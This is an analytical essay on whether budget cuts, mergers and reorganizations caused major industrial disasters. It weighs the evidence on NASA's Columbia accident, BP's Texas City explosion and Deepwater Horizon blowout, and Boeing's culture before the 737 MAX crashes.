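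In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the safety panel's chairman, told Congress that the panel's concern about safety was the strongest in his 15 years there. His warning was less of a prediction of the Columbia accident than it sounds, because the panel thought NASA was attending to the safety of each mission but not planning enough for its aging fleet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Retooling NASA's culture*. The panel had also recently praised NASA for allowing more time to refurbish the orbiters.

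The warnings were right about the general direction, but it would have been hard to know that at the time. From October 1995 through September 2002 the Shuttle flew 39 times without an accident. If the chance of losing a Shuttle was 2 percent per flight, the chance of such a run was 45 percent. If the cuts had doubled the risk to 4 percent, it was still 20 percent. Seven good years were only weak evidence that Garcia was wrong, although they must have felt like strong evidence to people at NASA. The warnings from Garcia, the panel and McDonald's team, as the board quotes them, also did not identify foam as the danger. They were reasons to restore checks and staff, but not to inspect a particular part of the Shuttle.

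### From the cuts to the foam strike

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked these changes to the accident through three developments: managers got used to foam loss, the schedule became tight, and the safety staff had too little power to intervene.

The Shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles that workers had to replace more than 300. The Shuttle kept landing safely, and NASA gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. The board called this the normalization of deviance, in which engineers accept one departure from the design because it did no serious harm, then take the next one as a sign that the vehicle is behaving as expected.

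In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the tank of the shuttle Atlantis and dented a ring on one of its boosters. It came from the bipod ramp, the same area that later shed the foam that hit Columbia. Managers gave the event a lower status than "in-flight anomaly", a classification that would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. They postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

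The schedule pressure came mainly from the International Space Station. The station was $4 billion over budget in 2001, and the White House put NASA on what amounted to two years' probation. To prove itself, NASA had to launch Node 2, a connecting module, by 19 February 2004, and repairs to unrelated faults had already used up the spare time in the schedule. The manager who led the mission team during Columbia's flight was also due to manage launch preparations for a later flight that had to stay on schedule.

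When engineers asked for pictures of the wing, managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" but didn't explain how. The engineers needed the pictures to find out whether there was a need. Safety representatives attended the relevant meetings but only listened and agreed. NASA's managers lacked the training to evaluate Boeing's damage estimate, so they relied on the contractor's interpretation.

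The last few months before the accident are well documented, with emails, recordings and review papers that show how managers classified the foam and what they said about the pictures. But the board cites no document showing that anyone played down foam because of the budget, or that a check on foam disappeared because a safety engineer lost a job. It inferred the connection between the cuts and the handling of foam from timing, from organizational research on such pressures, and above all from the resemblance to Challenger.

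The resemblance is striking, but the comparison was not entirely independent. One of the board's advisers, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, had developed the idea of normalized deviance in a 1996 book about Challenger. Investigators who already have a theory of one accident are more likely to recognize the same pattern in the next.

The board was also more cautious in some chapters than in others. On whether the budgets had threatened safe operation, it wrote that "there is no straightforward answer," though it concluded that the program was operating with too little margin. Three chapters later it stated that "history is cause" and that decisions by national leaders had set the accident in motion. Its executive summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), takes a middle position, listing years of limited resources as one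 of several organizational causes, the first being the compromises NASA made in the 1970s to get the Shuttle approved.

### Evidence against blaming the cuts

The history of foam loss is the evidence hardest to reconcile with blaming the cuts of the 1990s for the accident. Photographs show foam breaking off the left bipod ramp on seven flights, in 1983, 1990, 1992 (twice), 1994, 2002 and 2003. Five of the seven came before the Kraft report. Usable pictures exist for only 72 of 113 flights, so the true pattern could be different, but nothing suggests that foam loss became more common after the cuts.

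NASA had also come to accept foam loss early. After the 1983 flight, managers closed the matter once workers had repaired the tiles, and the papers for the next launch contained no record that anyone had fixed the cause. After a flight in June 1992 produced the largest area of tile damage yet, an office in Houston called the damage an accepted risk, and the tank project at Marshall said that foam loss wasn't a safety issue. NASA had announced its first savings goal by then, but most of the staff cuts, the Kraft report and the operations contract were still to come.

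NASA missed the foam losses of October 1992 and March 1994, and found them only when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked it to look through old pictures. Staff cuts could have made the film reviews less careful, though the board did not show that they had.

Reviewers at the time also thought the first cuts were harmless. NASA reduced the cost of operating the Shuttle by 21 percent between 1991 and 1994. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, found in 1994 that the savings came mainly from efficiencies and did not significantly affect what the program could do. Another analysis that year called the reductions a "healthy tightening up." Both reviews came before the larger changes of 1995 to 1997, so their findings apply only to the first few years.

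By the time of the accident, NASA had begun to reverse some of these changes. It stopped downsizing in 2000 and announced that the centers would hire several hundred people, and IFPTE reports that another 200 were hired for the Shuttle in 2002. Spending on upgrades had more than doubled since 1999. Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, moved control of the program back to headquarters in 2002, and O'Connor returned that year as head of safety. Someone tracking only budgets, staff numbers and reporting lines could reasonably have concluded in late 2002 that the danger was receding. The improvements may have come too late, since new staff take time to become useful, but this explanation, like the theories of drift, would fit almost any outcome.

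More money and attention after the accident didn't solve the problem either. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the group checking NASA's reforms reported that, after two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion, NASA was still setting unrealistic launch dates, skipping steps in its own procedures and underestimating combined risks. At one review in February 2005, a senior manager said that equipment did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody in the room objected. If these habits survived a disaster and a large increase in spending, the budget cuts are unlikely to be their only cause.

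The evidence for independent safety staff is stronger than the evidence against cuts as such, because it comes from comparing organizations with different structures, not only from the history of one agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the U.S. Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. In that program, the people who set technical requirements did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The rockets and their customers also differed in other ways, so independent checking can't account for the whole gap.

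The board therefore recommended a technical authority with its own funding, of the kind the MIT group later modeled. It did not recommend restoring staff to 1993 levels. On the board's evidence, the safety system was already weak before the cuts, which probably made it weaker and harder to repair. The board could not say whether Columbia would have survived without the cuts.

### NASA's staff cuts since 2025

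NASA rebuilt some of its checks after the accident. Besides setting up the technical authority, it rechartered the safety panel in November 2003 to provide independent, long-term oversight, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004).

In 2025 NASA began losing staff much faster than it had under Goldin, when it took most of the 1990s to shrink by a quarter. NASA reported that July that about 3,900 civil servants had agreed to leave under a government-wide resignation program. Together with ordinary departures, this would reduce its workforce from about 18,000 to 14,000.

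That same month, hundreds of current and former employees signed a protest letter called the Voyager Declaration. They objected to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and said that a growing culture of silence departed from the lessons of Columbia. Like Garcia 30 years earlier, they were insiders with jobs at stake, and they could name a safeguard but could not predict the next accident. The Shuttle's history suggests asking how many of those leaving had been checking other people's work, because the total number of departures is a poor guide to that.

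## BP before Deepwater Horizon: mergers, decentralization and cost cuts

NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programs they were supposed to check. BP went further and left safety largely to local managers whose pay depended mostly on profit and costs. Its mergers with Amoco and ARCO brought this arrangement to refineries that had worked differently, and in 2005 one of them exploded. The evidence linking that explosion to the post-merger changes is stronger than any in the Columbia case. Much less of that evidence applies to the Macondo well, which a different part of BP was drilling.

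### Managing by contract

John Browne, BP's chief executive from 1995 to 2007, ran the company as a collection of business units, each with its own leader. A refinery was usually one unit. Its leader had a performance contract with more senior executives that set targets for profit, costs, reliability and safety. The leader mostly decided how to meet these targets, and received an annual bonus that depended on meeting them. Headquarters in London wrote general safety policies and sent auditors. Managers of similar units advised one another in "peer groups".

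The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of how this worked. Health, safety and the environment typically made up less than 20 percent of a performance contract, while financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight. The safety part covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. In the bonus plan at the Texas City refinery, near Houston, "cost leadership" counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent.

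A leader with a corroding pipe therefore had a reason to delay replacing it. Replacement would raise that year's costs without improving the injury rate. If the pipe lasted another five years, the savings would count toward the leader's bonus and a successor would have to deal with the leak.

One change at Texas City suggests that these incentives affected behavior. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on the share of process safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in audits, that staff completed on time. BP then dropped that measure, and the share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change. Money was also tight in those years, so the bonus formula may not explain the whole decline.

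Contracts also shaped what headquarters knew. BP's policy was for unit leaders to report on safety to the chief executive each year, but staff combined the refineries' reports into one summary and then combined that with others. The summary Browne received for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety but left out three major accidents at Texas City that year, which had killed three people.

### After the Amoco and ARCO deals

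In 1998 BP had one refinery in North America. By 2000 it had five, four of them from Amoco and ARCO. Amoco had managed safety centrally, through a process safety group that reported to the senior vice president in charge of its oil business and issued detailed standards for the refineries.

BP disbanded the group and divided its work among different parts of the company. Voluntary committees took over some of it, mainly by sharing good practice. Amoco's former refineries kept using its engineering standards, but nobody updated them. BP replaced ARCO's central safety system in the same way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these changes saved money but left process safety staff without a direct line to senior refining executives.

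BP reorganized Texas City again in 2001, when it combined the refinery with four chemical plants and moved its process safety staff into a department that served all five. It dissolved the combined site in 2004. The refinery had nine plant managers after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. BP's policy called for managing such changes so that operations stayed safe, but managers at Texas City discussed the risks informally and generally skipped the formal review that the board thought reorganizations should get.

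The first large budget cut immediately followed the Amoco merger. In 1999 Browne told the business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining told his managers that this was more of an order than a loose target. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in one year. It saved on maintenance, inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 percent.

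The leader of another BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make it in full. Decentralization had given that leader enough freedom to resist, so it may have made refineries' safety depend heavily on who was in charge, rather than simply making them less safe.

The decline at Texas City also began before BP took over. According to one of BP's internal studies, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, and Amoco ran it for all but the last of those years. If that figure is comparable with the 23 percent fall in 1999, Amoco had already cut fixed costs to about 62 percent of their 1992 level by 1998 (0.48 ÷ 0.77), even though it had a strong central safety group.

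### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

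Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves emptied into a drum with an open stack, a design from the 1950s with no flare to burn off the vapor. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

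Some of the cuts affected the people running the unit that day. The board's chair told Congress that in 1999, to save money, BP removed one of the two control room operators who watched this unit and a neighboring one (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). Two years later, BP gave the remaining operator a third unit. A staffing assessment had recommended an extra operator for every startup of the unit, but BP did not assign one. Operators were probably also exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had reduced its central training staff from 28 to eight.

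This path is more direct than any between NASA's budget cuts and the foam strike. A second operator might have noticed that liquid was going into the tower and none was coming out, but could also have missed it, because the gauge was wrong and the control screen did not make the imbalance obvious.

It is harder to blame the merger for the drum's lack of a flare, because both owners had a chance to add one. Amoco replaced the drum in 1997 with similar equipment and no flare, although its own standards called for one when it made a major modification. BP's engineers proposed connecting the unit to a flare in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option. Neither company investigated the eight earlier releases of flammable material from the stack.

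The Chemical Safety Board modeled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia investigation and so looked for organizational causes, which makes it less surprising that the two inquiries reached similar conclusions. But BP employees and consultants had written down much of the Texas City evidence before the explosion.

### Warnings inside the refinery

In 2002 the new director of BP's Houston-area plants thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 releases of oil and gas products in 2000 and 2001 and warned of a major accident. It proposed spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly for docks, storage tanks and other infrastructure. It also recommended finding out what the processing units needed, but nobody did, and the 2005 explosion was in one of those units.

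A follow-up study traced the Texas City refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. In 2003 BP's auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent the money they had and did not ask for what the risks required. In 2004 BP's central auditors reviewed the safety audits of 35 business units and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. This was a bad sign for BP as a whole, but the problems were too common for the finding to have helped anyone single out Texas City.

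Measures of process safety were much better at singling out the Texas City refinery. Hazardous material escaped from its equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. In July 2004, managers showed a visiting executive their "best ever" injury rate. The next month, the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City had accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety failures so far that year.

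Eight days before the explosion, the Texas City refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Its past record already made a death likely. 23 workers had died there in 30 years, and if deaths had come one at a time at that rate, the chance of at least one in 18 months was about 68 percent (1 − e⁻¹·¹⁵). An email that February was more revealing, because in it the safety manager warned that the refinery was on the verge of "something bigger".

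### The Telos survey

The refinery's leader had also asked outsiders for what he called the "brutal facts". In late 2004 the Telos Group, a safety culture consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. BP had about 1,800 employees at the site.

In January 2005, Telos reported that employees said the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget above all else. They blamed most accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing. The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents," especially among those who worked closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". Telos also heard that managers found it more acceptable to save on maintenance because the consequences might come after they had left, a way of thinking that the performance contracts encouraged.

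The consultants were asked what made safety so difficult at Texas City, and they pointed to the merger, the turnover of managers and the combined site. They wrote, "We have never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes." New safety programs tended to end when the managers who had started them left.

The survey is some of the best evidence on how BP's changes affected safety, because hindsight could not have influenced the answers. It had no formal comparison group, and employees are not always right about which hazards matter most. But the consultants had worked with other organizations, and senior contractors who knew the neighboring plants described hazards at Texas City that they said those plants would not have had.

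The leader accepted the findings and summarized them for his supervisors on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion. In the same summary, he reported that the refinery had earned a record profit of more than $1 billion in 2004. BP's executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The injury rate therefore not only failed to reveal the danger but also led them to discount the warnings they had.

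### How much the budget cuts mattered

In late 2004, BP's refining executives set a "challenge" to cut another 25 percent for 2005. Early budget documents for Texas City showed this as a cut in capital spending, including spending on safe operation. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it back.

The first 25 percent cut, in 1999, reduced staff and training at Texas City and had six years to take effect before the tower overflowed. The second applied to a budget year that had begun less than three months before the overflow, so it can't have affected the equipment much. It may have affected morale more, since the leader said it made employees doubt whether BP was serious about changing its culture.

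BP objected to the board's findings on budget cuts, and some figures in the board's report support the company. Texas City increased maintenance spending by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004. It was spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, according to an industry benchmark. In 2004, its managers set a goal of closing a 25 percent gap.

The board answered that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Neglect can raise a refinery's maintenance spending because more equipment fails. But lack of money does not fully explain the immediate causes. Managers knew before the startup that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly, and they went ahead without repairing them. Merritt told Congress that following and enforcing existing federal safety rules would probably have prevented the accident, though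 she also blamed budget pressure for poor maintenance, training and staffing.

The total budget would have been a misleading sign in 2004, when it was rising for bad reasons. The number of control room operators or the list of broken instruments would have been more useful to anyone who could get that information.

### Grangemouth, the Baker Panel and Alaska

Texas City went through a merger and decentralization at the same time, so we can't tell from it which did more damage. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland helps separate their effects, because BP had owned it for decades before the mergers. Between 29 May and 10 June 2000, the refinery had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a large fire. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the National Commission's 2011 report on the oil spill, describes all three as potentially life-threatening.

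Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and published its report in 2003. It found that BP's decentralized management had produced very different systems and cultures within the company and made it harder to develop a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. The investigators also thought that managers had emphasized short-term costs too much.

Three BP engineers agreed in a 2004 article, writing that safety "was unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions" at Grangemouth and that staff eventually stopped asking the right questions. They also warned that injury figures were a poor guide to process safety. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City, so someone at the refinery understood these problems a year before the explosion. But the people who understood them did not control the budget or the performance contracts.

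After Texas City, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state, to examine safety at its five U.S. refineries. In January 2007, the Baker Panel reported significant process safety problems at all five and "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence major decisions. It also thought BP relied too much on injury rates, and called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking".

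Unlike most inquiries, the Baker Panel also examined sites that had not had a disaster like the one at Texas City. These were four other refineries, including one that BP had owned before the mergers. The panel found weak process safety there too, which suggests that BP's way of managing was a more likely source of the problem than the mergers, as Hopkins's theory would also predict. However, the panel did not set out to find the root causes of the explosion, and it did not compare BP's refineries with those of other companies.

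The panel did not set out to find the root causes of the explosion, though, and it did not compare BP's refineries with those of other companies.

In March 2006, corroded BP pipelines at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil. Merritt compared the Chemical Safety Board's findings with those of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy BP had hired to study the leak. In Alaska, too, executives had set budgets from above without analyzing the risks. Senior managers stayed about three years on average, and the corrosion specialists were four levels below the local leadership. The injury rate was the only explicit target for managing risk in the performance contracts. Merritt accepted the consultants' conclusions without investigating the leak independently.

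### From the refineries to the Gulf of Mexico

Browne's successor, Tony Hayward, announced a restructuring in October 2007. He reduced BP's main business segments from three to two and planned to remove up to four layers of management in some places, according to the Associated Press' *BP, lagging its peers, restructures* (2007). Hayward said BP had become too complex and inconsistent. He promised to listen more to front-line staff and named safety as one of his three priorities.

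It is unclear whether Hayward's restructuring centralized control. Removing management layers brings headquarters closer to the units, but Hayward also wanted individuals to be fully accountable for what they controlled, which sounds much like the old system. The restructuring was also partly a response to BP's accidents, so simply counting reorganizations as warning signs would have included both this attempted remedy and the changes it was meant to correct.

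After Texas City, BP developed a stronger system for managing risk and introduced it in stages between 2006 and 2009. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it came too late to benefit the planning and drilling of the Macondo well. The board also found no process safety measures in the individual performance plans of BP staff responsible for the rig. BP was still making the same omission five years after Texas City, which is the clearest connection between Browne's system and Deepwater Horizon. The omission does not show that the plans led anyone at Macondo to make a particular decision.

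### The April 2010 reorganization

The change closest to the blowout came at the beginning of April 2010, when BP reorganized its Gulf exploration unit. Until then, the engineers and operations staff for a well had reported to the same manager. At Macondo this was Ian Little, who could settle disagreements between them himself. The reorganization gave engineering and operations separate chains of command. The lowest-ranking person in charge of both was now Pat O'Bryan, the head of drilling and completions for the whole Gulf.

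That reorganization centralized control, although only within the Gulf unit. It moved the final say on disputes from the managers of individual well teams to a regional executive. It also gave engineers their own chain of command, similar to what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA. BP's last reorganization before the blowout was therefore roughly the opposite of the decentralization that critics blamed for Texas City. But it did not create an independent safety authority, because both chains of command ended with the executive responsible for getting wells drilled.

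The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the reorganization caused delays and distractions. David Sims, the engineering leader who had been arguing with his operations counterpart, John Guide, became Guide's boss. Sims's replacement, Gregg Walz, had not worked on the well before March and may have needed longer to make decisions. Guide told BP's investigators that decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. Before the reorganization took effect, O'Bryan had asked managers whether uncertainty about it explained their recent poor performance.

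Responsibility for safety was also unclear. One of the well's engineers told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was supposed to ensure that the team followed BP's drilling safety standards. Those standards required a formal risk assessment of the cement job. BP admitted that such an assessment might have led the team to test the cement, but nobody seems to have raised it. The commission's lawyers did not show that anyone would have raised it under the old structure, and declined to judge which structure was better.

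The events of 20 April also weaken the case against the reorganization. When the pressure test gave a strange result, BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a Transocean crew member's explanation, the "bladder effect", which experts later agreed does not exist. O'Bryan and Sims were both visiting the rig at the time, but nobody consulted them. After the blowout, O'Bryan read an email setting out the theory and replied with several lines of question marks.

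The executive with authority over both engineering and operations was aboard the rig, so supervisors could still have consulted him despite the reorganization, and he would probably have rejected the explanation. BP had no clear rule requiring its supervisors to get a second opinion about a confusing test, and the commission's lawyers did not trace that gap to any merger or reorganization.

### A good drilling record and two other companies

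*Changing Business as Usual* lists BP's earlier accidents in Scotland, Texas and Alaska, which make Deepwater Horizon look like the next in a series. It also notes that BP's recent safety record in offshore drilling in the Gulf was "reportedly excellent", which is surprising if decentralization and cost targets had weakened safety throughout the company. However, blowouts are rare, so that record is not strong evidence that BP drilled safely.

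BP's contractors also made serious mistakes. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting good results. Transocean nearly had a blowout in the North Sea in December 2009, when a barrier failed after its crew had tested it. The company discussed the lessons with its North Sea crews and later posted a warning online, but there is no sign that anyone on Deepwater Horizon saw it.

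Because Transocean and Halliburton worked in almost every ocean, commission co-chair William Reilly reluctantly concluded from the two contractors' failures that "we have a system-wide problem" (McCoy, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*). If he was right, BP's mergers and decentralization explain less of the accident, since companies with different histories had similar weaknesses.

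The contractors' mistakes at Macondo are not fully independent evidence that the problem extended beyond BP's management, because BP was running the well and supervising both contractors. Transocean's near miss is better evidence, and so is a blowout off Australia in August 2009. Halliburton had cemented that well for another operator, and the cement failed. But the Australian inquiry held the operator responsible and declined to criticize Halliburton, so the case is stronger evidence of a problem in the industry than of one at Halliburton.

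### Reorganizations after the spill

BP centralized after the blowout. Bob Dudley, who succeeded Hayward in 2010, took more direct control of operations, and the company created a separate safety division. Two years later BP partly reversed these changes, according to a Reuters report summarized in Ausick's *BP Reorganizing Production Operations*. BP kept the safety division separate but put exploration and production, which Dudley had split into three units, back under one executive so that Dudley could spend more time on strategy.

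This combination shows that a company can decentralize its business without decentralizing its safety staff. After the Amoco merger, BP had decentralized both. An outsider who read a headline about a "return to decentralization" could not have known from it whether BP was decentralizing only the business or the safety staff as well.

In 2026 BP reorganized again under Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive on 1 April. BP had three chief executives and three chairmen within three years, according to Blum's *BP's new CEO Meg O'Neill rips up the energy giant's playbook* (2026). Like Hayward, O'Neill wanted to make BP simpler. She announced that the company would have two main segments, one for producing oil and gas and one for refining and selling them. It had been reporting its results in four, according to Argus Media's *BP to simplify organisational structure* (2026).

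In June BP said that the reorganization, which took effect on 1 July, involved no job cuts, the financial journalist 李 (2026) reported in *英国石油巨头BP新CEO大洗牌*. By the end of July it was planning to cut about 700 jobs. These were 8 percent of the 8,500 "non-frontline" roles that had belonged to its production and operations business, according to an internal email described in The Straits Times' *BP to cut 700 jobs globally* (2026). BP expected no material change to its frontline teams, which include operators, technicians and maintenance workers.

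BP has reorganized so often since 1998 that almost any accident there would come within a few years of a reorganization. The job cuts are more specific, but it is unclear which roles were cut. "Non-frontline" could cover anyone from marketing staff to the engineers who check whether a design is safe, and it would have included Amoco's central process safety group.

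## Boeing before the 737 MAX: the 1997 merger and the 2001 headquarters move

Boeing's critics trace the 737 MAX crashes to a merger 21 years earlier, but many of their witnesses spoke up only after 346 people had died. There is less evidence from before the crashes than there is for BP's Texas City refinery, where auditors and consultants recorded much of what was wrong before the explosion. However, an engineer's paper on outsourcing and a ten-year survey of employees both date from well before the crashes, so hindsight about the MAX cannot have influenced them.

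### New managers and a new headquarters

When Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in August 1997, it gained a large military business and a failing airliner business, the former Douglas Aircraft Company. Employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), an article in the union newspaper Northwest Labor Press, says that most top executives and directors seemed to come from McDonnell Douglas after the merger. However, Philip Condit, an engineer who had worked at Boeing since the 1960s, stayed on as chief executive for six more years. Harry Stonecipher, who had come from McDonnell Douglas to be Boeing's president, replaced him in December 2003.

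Stonecipher told employees in a 1998 speech to stop behaving like a family and become a team, where anyone who didn't perform would lose their place. He also wanted double-digit profit margins. Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues criticize him in *Rough Landings* (2010) but concede that the old Boeing had become "somewhat bloated" and needed to change quickly. Boeing was also in a production crisis. In October 1997 it stopped its 737 and 747 assembly lines for several weeks because it lacked the parts and trained workers to keep up with orders, and that year it reported its first annual loss in half a century. Boeing had accepted those orders before the merger, so it would have been under pressure to cut costs even without the merger.

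In February 2000 more than 15,000 Boeing engineers and technicians went on strike for 40 days. The formal dispute was over pay, bonuses and medical costs, though many strikers said the company no longer respected its engineers. Boeing struggled to deliver airplanes without the strikers and conceded much of what their union wanted. The strike is good evidence that engineers and managers had fallen out within three years of the merger, but it is weak evidence of how either side treated safety.

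A year later Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters away from Seattle, and it opened its Chicago offices in September 2001. Condit said Boeing was moving because it now had large defense and space businesses in other states, and because its top executives should be close to customers and investors and separate from any one business. He thought executives based next to a big factory inevitably got drawn into running it.

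Only about 500 people worked at the new headquarters. The move put more distance between the engineers near Seattle who later designed the 737 MAX and the executives who decided how much to spend on new airplanes, as Condit had intended. The airliner division kept its own leaders near Seattle, so those engineers still worked near the managers directly above them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats the merger and the move as a single change and offers no evidence about the effect of the move alone.

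### Hart-Smith's warning about outsourcing

The engineer L. J. Hart-Smith presented *Out-sourced Profits* (2001) at an internal Boeing symposium in February 2001, arguing that Boeing was in danger of outsourcing itself out of business. He worked in Long Beach, California, where Douglas had built its airliners, and he used Douglas as a cautionary example. Douglas had relied heavily on subcontractors for the DC-10, and by his account they made all the profits while Douglas paid for all the overruns.

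Part of his argument was about accounting. A company that outsources a part has to write a more exact specification for it, ship it, and send its own staff to check the supplier's work. Its accountants charge these costs as overhead to the work still done in-house. That work then looks more expensive than it is, so managers outsource more of it, and the overhead on the remaining work rises further.

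Hart-Smith also called a popular financial measure, return on net assets, "a serious threat to the survival of any organization" that used it to judge performance. The measure is profit divided by the value of the factories, tools and other assets used to earn it. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year on assets of $100 million, a return of 10 percent. If the company sells half of those assets to a supplier and the plant's profit falls to $7 million, the return rises to 14 percent. The plant's managers appear to have done better, although the plant earns 30 percent less.

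The engineers and managers who heard the lecture received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Boeing's executives nevertheless outsourced much more work on the 787 Dreamliner, a long-range airliner for which suppliers designed as well as built large sections and shared the financial risk. Hart-Smith turned out to be right about the costs. The 787 was more than three years late and ran up over $28 billion in deferred production costs, according to the radio reporter Ashley Gross's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (2015).

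His paper is weaker evidence about safety. In the abstract, he warns of lost profits, skills and facilities, but does not mention accidents. The kind of outsourcing he described also had little to do with the MAX crashes, because Boeing's own engineers decided how MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, should behave.

The paper gives some support to those who blame mergers. Hart-Smith wrote that Douglas had built its earlier DC-8 almost entirely in one plant and dropped that policy after McDonnell bought the company. But he did not claim that McDonnell Douglas had brought the problem to Boeing. He thought suppliers had already taken the profits on some airplanes assembled in Seattle, and he said companies throughout the aircraft industry had for years told each department to minimize its own costs.

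### The employee surveys

Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Patricia Sikora began surveying Boeing's employees in 1996, the year before the merger, so they had a baseline that studies of disasters rarely have. The National Institutes of Health funded the work, according to the University of Puget Sound, where two of the researchers taught.

The researchers mailed questionnaires to about 5,000 randomly chosen employees, out of more than 80,000 who worked for Boeing around Seattle, and ran the survey four times over ten years. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups. Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* (2009) reports 3,500 participants, from assembly-line workers to senior managers.

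The group found that satisfaction and commitment fell sharply after the merger, while stress rose. Morale recovered after Boeing launched the 787 program in 2003. The fullest published comparison is *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008), which followed 525 people through all four rounds. It calls the employer only "a large company", but the dates and events match Boeing's. By the last round, most attitudes toward the job and the company had returned to their first-round levels. Effects on health and family life lasted longer, and some were positive.

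By the last survey, in 2006, five years before Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX, the people who had lived through the merger felt about as good about their work as they had before it. This is a problem for the idea that the merger did permanent damage, but it may be because many of the unhappiest employees had left. The 525 were only about a tenth of those who got the first questionnaire, and Moore told the Northwest Labor Press that people who left felt much better off. Those who stayed had more depression and higher blood pressure than those who left, even after the researchers allowed for age and earlier health.

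Events other than the merger also affected Boeing in those ten years. Airlines cut their orders after the attacks of September 2001, and Boeing laid off tens of thousands of people. Grunberg thought the company's "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs" had hurt morale more than its new manufacturing methods had. He said Boeing had always laid people off when orders fell, but layoffs were now part of its business strategy.

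Satisfaction is in any case a poor measure of safety, since people can be content in a dangerous company. Greenberg and colleagues' most relevant finding is that Boeing had developed a culture of "fear, distrust and silence" that kept important information from managers. They thought this culture had emerged around the time of the merger, and said it had silenced employees who thought Boeing was giving away too much of the 787. They published this in December 2010, before Boeing decided to build the MAX. Their evidence was employees' accounts of the 787 rather than a survey score that had fallen since 1996, so the date they gave for the culture's start is less certain than its existence.

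In follow-up interviews with three dozen current and retired workers, those who had worked at Boeing before the merger blamed it for much of their discontent. People hired later almost always rated the culture more highly, Gross reports, and one of them saw nothing wrong with the company's "number one goal" being profits. The older workers may have been nostalgic, or the newcomers may have had nothing to compare Boeing with.

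### What people said after the crashes

Employees' accounts became much more specific about safety after 2018. Current and former staff told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing had once been an engineer's paradise, but that costs and schedules had slowly displaced technical judgment. Adam Dickson, who retired from Boeing in 2018 after 30 years, said that managers' goals had come to include specific cost reductions. He told Catchpole (2019), in *Boeing's CEO Says Its Culture Will Fix Its Problems*, that teams with a serious problem would keep quiet and hope that another team had to admit to a delay first. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, denied that the company had a wider cultural problem and described the mistakes on the MAX as isolated.

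Dickson's account fits the silence that Greenberg and colleagues described nine years earlier, which makes it more credible. But the people who contact a congressional inquiry are not a random sample of a company's employees, and by then they had all read that the merger was to blame.

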